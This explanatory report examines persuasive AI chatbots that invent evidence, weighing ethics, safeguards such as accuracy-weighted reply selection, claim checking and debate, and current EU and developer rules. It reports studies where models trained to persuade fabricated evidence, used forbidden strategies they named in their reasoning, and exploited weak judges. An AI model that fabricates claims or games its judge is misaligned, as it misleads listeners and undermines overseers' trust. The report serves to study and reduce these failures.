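The third adviser knows that his study doesn't exist. A health service that uses a persuasive chatbot might be in a different position. It tells the chatbot to give many facts and knows from testing that some will be false, but it wishes they were all true. Many philosophers hold that harm someone foresees but doesn't intend, such as the pain a dentist causes by filling a tooth, can be easier to justify than harm they intend. This idea is known as the doctrine of double effect.

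One way to apply this is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if every claim were true. The third adviser's plan would, in a sense, but he chose a claim he knew was false. The health service chose only to supply many claims, and the evidence so far suggests that false claims are more likely a byproduct of supplying so many than the source of its success. It can therefore fairly say that it didn't set out to deceive anyone.

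That defence has limits. The doctrine normally requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and a decent person also avoids harm they can easily prevent. A dentist who had an anaesthetic and didn't use it could not excuse the pain as a side effect. An accuracy instruction takes one sentence in a prompt, and in the conspiracy experiments it made the model little or no less persuasive when it argued against a theory. A health service that leaves out the instruction in the hope of a few more vaccinations is at best careless with the truth.

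For Ruth, the intention changes very little. If the chatbot invents the study of two million people, she has the same false belief, and the same fragile reason for a true one, as if a human had made it up. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output also depends on how the output is likely to affect people, so it can apply even if nobody meant to mislead. Intention does change the blame, because the third adviser lied to her, while the health service failed to prevent a falsehood it knew was likely.

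### If everyone who feels certain does the same

Even if a health service could satisfy all four premises, anyone else who felt equally certain could make the same argument. When researchers first showed that chatbots could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in New Zealand asked what would happen if somebody "flipped the switch". The later experiments showed that a model can raise belief about as well as it can lower it.

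The results for standard GPT-4o allow a rough test of this symmetry objection. Let *q* be the share of certain people who are right. When they are right, freedom to invent evidence moves listeners 1.92 points further towards the truth than the accuracy instruction does (12.9 instead of 10.98). When they are wrong, it moves listeners 7.35 points further from the truth (11.9 instead of 4.55). A rule that lets all of them invent evidence helps on average only if:

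1.92 × *q* > 7.35 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 79 percent. If accuracy doesn't reduce persuasion at all when the conclusion is true, the rule never helps, and it does harm unless everyone is right. If accuracy reduces persuasion by five points, the threshold falls to about 60 percent. These figures are only a guide, because the calculation assumes that a point of belief matters equally in both directions, ignores the harm of side beliefs, and is based on one model and one kind of topic.

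A health service can be 99 percent sure of its conclusion, well above the threshold, and still be wrong. When two groups are each certain of opposite answers to a factual question, at most one is right, so if a rule covered only such pairs, *q* could not exceed 50 percent. The accuracy instruction weakens false conclusions far more than true ones, so it works without anyone having to settle who is right.

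A defender could restrict the permission to institutions with a good record. This is reasonable, since societies already give some people powers that others lack, but it brings back the problem of who certifies the conclusion. The defender could also point out that propagandists will invent evidence whatever the rule. But if health services invent studies too, propagandists become harder to recognize, because the public can no longer treat an invented study as a sign that its source can't be trusted.

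Sceptics doubt that AI persuasion will matter much outside experiments. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuaded best in their own study may be the hardest to sustain in ordinary life. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

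On the other side, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so these chatbots already have their attention.

Small persuasive effects would weaken the symmetry objection, because a misguided campaign would mislead fewer people. They would weaken the case for deployment just as much, because an inaccurate vaccine chatbot would also lead to fewer extra vaccinations. But the damage from being found out might not be any smaller, since a news story about a health service whose chatbot invented a study could reach millions of people who had never talked to the chatbot.

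## Safeguards and rules for persuasive AI

A health service can try to keep its chatbot from inventing studies by telling it to be accurate, or it can correct false claims afterwards. Costello and colleagues tested both methods, with some success. The service could also make accuracy part of how the chatbot chooses its replies, check every claim before it is sent, help people check claims themselves, or have a second chatbot argue the other side. Most of the evidence from human participants concerns the last two methods.

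### Choosing replies for persuasion and accuracy

In the main study, reward-model selection sent whichever candidate reply was predicted to change opinion most. A system could also have a second model estimate each candidate's accuracy, then combine the two estimates in one of two ways. The weighted form adds them:

score = predicted change in opinion + λ × share of claims accurate

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy is worth in points of persuasion. The other form discards every reply in which the share of accurate claims is below a chosen minimum, then sends the most persuasive of those left.

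Suppose a model arguing for free school meals writes three candidates:

| Reply | Predicted change | Claims accurate | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 points | 3 of 5 (60%) | **9.2** | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| B | 7.2 points | 4 of 5 (80%) | 8.8 | **11.2** | 15.2 |
| C | 6.0 points | 2 of 2 (100%) | 8.0 | 11.0 | **16.0** |

The weighted form gives A when λ is below 4, B when it is between 4 and 6, and C when it is above 6. A minimum of 50 percent also gives A, while 75 percent gives B and 90 percent gives C.

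The two forms choose different replies when an inaccurate reply is unusually persuasive. A fourth candidate with a predicted change of 12 points and only 40 percent of its claims accurate would score 14.0 at λ = 5 and win easily, but a 75 percent minimum would exclude it. The minimum form needs a fallback when no candidate passes, such as sending a reply that makes no claims.

Both forms also reward caution, because a reply that states one obvious fact counts as perfectly accurate. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about factual accuracy rather than persuasion, addresses a similar problem by rewarding a model for the average truthfulness of its claims and for including verified facts.

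#### A test with a simulated juror

The closest test of the weighted form used training instead of selection. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had two small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence not on the list counted as fabricated. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges.

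When the researchers rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six against a juror who was hard to convince. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for each type of misaligned strategy, such as giving false information or pressuring the juror:

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

The formula also includes a small bonus for correct formatting. Belief was scored from 0 to 1, so the penalty for one misaligned strategy cancelled out the reward for moving the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. The penalty reduced the number of these strategies by 56.7 percent for the smaller model and 55.3 percent for the larger. When the models first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72.1 and 60.5 percent.

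The trade-off was a much smaller gain in persuasiveness. Training with the penalty increased the shift in the juror's belief by 26 to 49 percent. Training for persuasion alone, with a simpler prompt, increased it by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger.

Most of the improvement came from less coercion. Distortion, which includes false information, was harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty counted each strategy only once per trial, so a prosecutor who had already fabricated one piece of evidence could fabricate five more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim would close this loophole.

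Written guidance on which strategies to avoid helped at first, but its effect faded as the models were trained to persuade. The models identified the forbidden strategies in their reasoning but still used them in their arguments. An instruction to be accurate might therefore be less effective after a model has been trained to persuade.

These results may not carry over to people. The same Qwen model played the juror and counted the misaligned strategies, so the prosecutors may have learned what persuades that particular model and which misaligned strategies it fails to count. Wei and colleagues also found that false information was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, an association the main study did not find in people.

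### Checking claims before sending

A system can instead leave the choice of reply alone and remove false claims from it. The most persuasive conversations in the main study averaged about 6.75 false claims and 15.75 true ones. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of the false claims and wrongly removes 10 percent of the true ones:

- false claims left: 6.75 × 0.2 = 1.35
- true claims left: 15.75 × 0.9 = 14.18
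- share false: 1.35 / 15.53 = about 9 percent

People would hear about 1.4 false claims out of 15.5, instead of nearly seven out of 22.5. With seven fewer claims in total, the conversation's persuasive effect would fall by perhaps two points.

The share of remaining claims that are false depends much more on how many false claims the checker catches than on how many true ones it drops. If it removed 20 percent of the true claims instead of 10, the false share would rise only from 9 to 10 percent. If it caught 50 percent of the false claims instead of 80, the false share would rise from 9 to 19 percent. Automated checkers are probably weakest on obscure claims.

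Letting the persuader rewrite rejected claims also gives false claims more chances to pass the checker. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT judged more than 700 claims and was right about 80 percent of the time. When given the same question ten times, it sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times. If such a checker accepts a false claim half the time, the claim has an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.5³). The system should therefore permanently block rejected claims, including reworded versions.

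The checker also needs to be separate from the persuader, and something must stop the false claims it finds from reaching the listener. Wei and colleagues trained the models playing prosecutors to recognize fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned strategies the models used hardly changed. The models were also worse at spotting fabrications when questioned mid-trial, as the prosecutor, than when asked outside the trial.

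Even a perfect checker would not stop paltering. In the earlier example of a food additive, it would pass the chatbot's description of three studies and do nothing about the seven studies the chatbot left out. An imperfect checker could even make a message more misleading by wrongly removing a true claim, such as the warning about a rare side effect. To catch paltering, a checker would have to search for what the message omits and judge whether it would change the listener's mind, which is much harder than looking up a statement.

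### Verification by the user

Users can also check claims themselves. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was. They also assigned each person to one of four conditions: no way to verify the answer, a cue about verification, a button they had to click to continue, or a button they could ignore.

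People trusted the more conversational assistant more, which the researchers attribute to a weaker sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. The cue alone did little. Trust fell only among people who clicked an optional button, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news release. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report on the experiment, gives the number who used the button as 61 out of 122.

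McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while the newspaper describes it as a verification button that didn't work. Either way, the cue gave people no evidence about the claim they had just read.

The clearest evidence that checking reduces trust comes from the required button, because people were randomly assigned to click it. Those who chose to click the optional button may already have been suspicious. To get the full benefit, a health service would have to make checking compulsory, which would soon become tiresome in a conversation with 20 claims.

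The assistant was also wrong every time, so the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious. The conversation followed a script, and people may behave differently when they can ask their own questions.

People will rarely check every claim, and how much a few checks help depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 30 percent of its claims are false, someone who checks three at random has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one false claim (1 − 0.7³). For GPT-5.6 Terra, with about 4 percent of claims rated inaccurate, the chance is 12 percent. User checking therefore works best against chatbots that often make false claims. It could backfire when a chatbot palters, or misleads with true statements, because someone who checks three claims and finds them all true has more reason to trust the rest.

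### An opposing speaker

An opponent has a reason to bring up the evidence that a persuader leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge who hadn't read it picked one. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser. A tool marked every quotation that really appeared in the story.

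| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers made the speakers more persuasive with a method much like the main study's reward-model selection. Each speaker wrote up to 16 candidate arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. More selection made model judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser with no one to reply, but more accurate when they heard two debaters who could answer each other. In the debates, being more persuasive helped speakers more when they had the right answer than when they had the wrong one.

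The change in incentives can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a false claim gains *g* points if nobody exposes it and loses *c* points if somebody does, and that the chance of exposure is *d*. The claim is worth making only if:

(1 − *d*) × *g* > *d* × *c*

If the penalty for being exposed is three times the reward for succeeding, a false claim benefits the persuader on average only when the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. The chance may often be that low when a lone persuader is talking to someone who knows little about the subject. It is higher when there is an opponent who has read the same evidence and wins by exposing errors.

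An opponent can also counter paltering. In the food additive example, an opponent could describe the seven missing studies, which would lower the listener's belief in the link from 93 percent to 3 percent.

An AI persuader working alone may become more dangerous as it improves. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, language models benefited less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. The paper suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

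#### Training debaters and fooling judges

Khan and colleagues selected arguments rather than training the models to debate, but later experiments have included training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes two such experiments. In the first, by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), models trained by debating themselves led judges to correct answers more often. In the second, by Wells and colleagues (2026), training against a weaker model judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

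*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less exploitation of this kind with debate than with ordinary training on another model's feedback. Some can remain, because a debater that has found a judge's blind spot can win without being right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers like their own. Khan and colleagues limited the length of the debates and swapped the speakers' order to counter the first two biases.

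Debate strategies developed to persuade may generalize better than those developed to be correct. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared the two. The strategies developed for correctness often did better on the questions used to develop them, but those developed for persuasion frequently did as well or better on new questions. This advantage was less consistent for a medium-sized model, and the strategies developed for correctness did slightly better when there were 100 questions to learn from.

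Early experiments with short debates on the same kind of reading questions, however, did not make judges more accurate. The 2026 paper on human and AI judges found that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker models do so. That is encouraging for chatbots that talk to people, though people who agree to judge debates may pay more attention than someone asking a chatbot about a vaccine.

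A health service might reasonably object to presenting the opposing case when the evidence strongly favours vaccination. In the story experiment, human judges still chose the wrong answer 12 percent of the time after a debate, and an honest adviser with the right answer might do better. But the judges' 78 percent accuracy with a single adviser is an average over right and wrong advisers, since judges couldn't know which kind they had. Debate is most useful when nobody can confirm the right answer in advance. Policy questions have no correct answer for a judge to reach, although an opponent could still expose false claims.

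### Laws and developers' policies

These safeguards are of little use if nobody has to adopt them. Existing rules mostly target deliberate deception or severe harm, but the false claims in the main study were probably a byproduct of asking models for many facts.

#### European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three further conditions hold:

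- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the wording "aims to, or has the effect", a company can break the rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's introductory recitals, it need not intend the harm either. But the technique must still be manipulative or deceptive. If "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones, the ban doesn't cover accidental false statements.

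The harm condition excludes many other cases. Someone who gets a safe vaccine because of an invented study has probably not suffered significant harm, although someone who ignores chest pain because a chatbot said there were no serious side effects might have. A nine-point shift in opinion about facial recognition may not count as a decision.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must assess. The chapter describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Unintended errors don't fit that description well, and the code sets no minimum for accuracy. A developer could still measure such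 errors as part of its assessment, since a model that persuades millions of people with false claims can do damage whatever its purpose.

#### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Under its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, models should not lie or deliberately withhold information that would change the user's understanding. Under a separate part, they should avoid factual errors and express uncertainty. OpenAI's rules therefore cover unintended inaccuracy, but as a quality issue rather than a persuasion issue.

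Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes further on paltering. It rules out false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. It also requires Claude to be no more confident than the evidence allows, which applies to honest mistakes too. However, the honesty rules cover sincere assertions and exempt persuasive writing that a user has asked for. They do not clearly exempt a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade the user.

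Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition applies to models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm on a severe scale. This threshold is based on a model's capabilities, so it doesn't depend on intent, but ordinary factual errors would fall far below it. Google's separate policy for users prohibits misleading content made to deceive, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes.

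A written policy also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both made many false claims when allowed to invent evidence.

Regulators could enforce a rule based on measured accuracy without having to establish anyone's intent. They could require anyone deploying a persuasive chatbot to test it with the prompt it will use in deployment, publish the share of its claims that are false, and keep that share below a set limit. The main study's checking procedure could be used to measure the share once human fact-checkers had tested the procedure on the models concerned. Such a rule would cover the health service's accidental falsehoods as well as a propagandist's deliberate ones, but a chatbot that misled people using only true statements would still pass.
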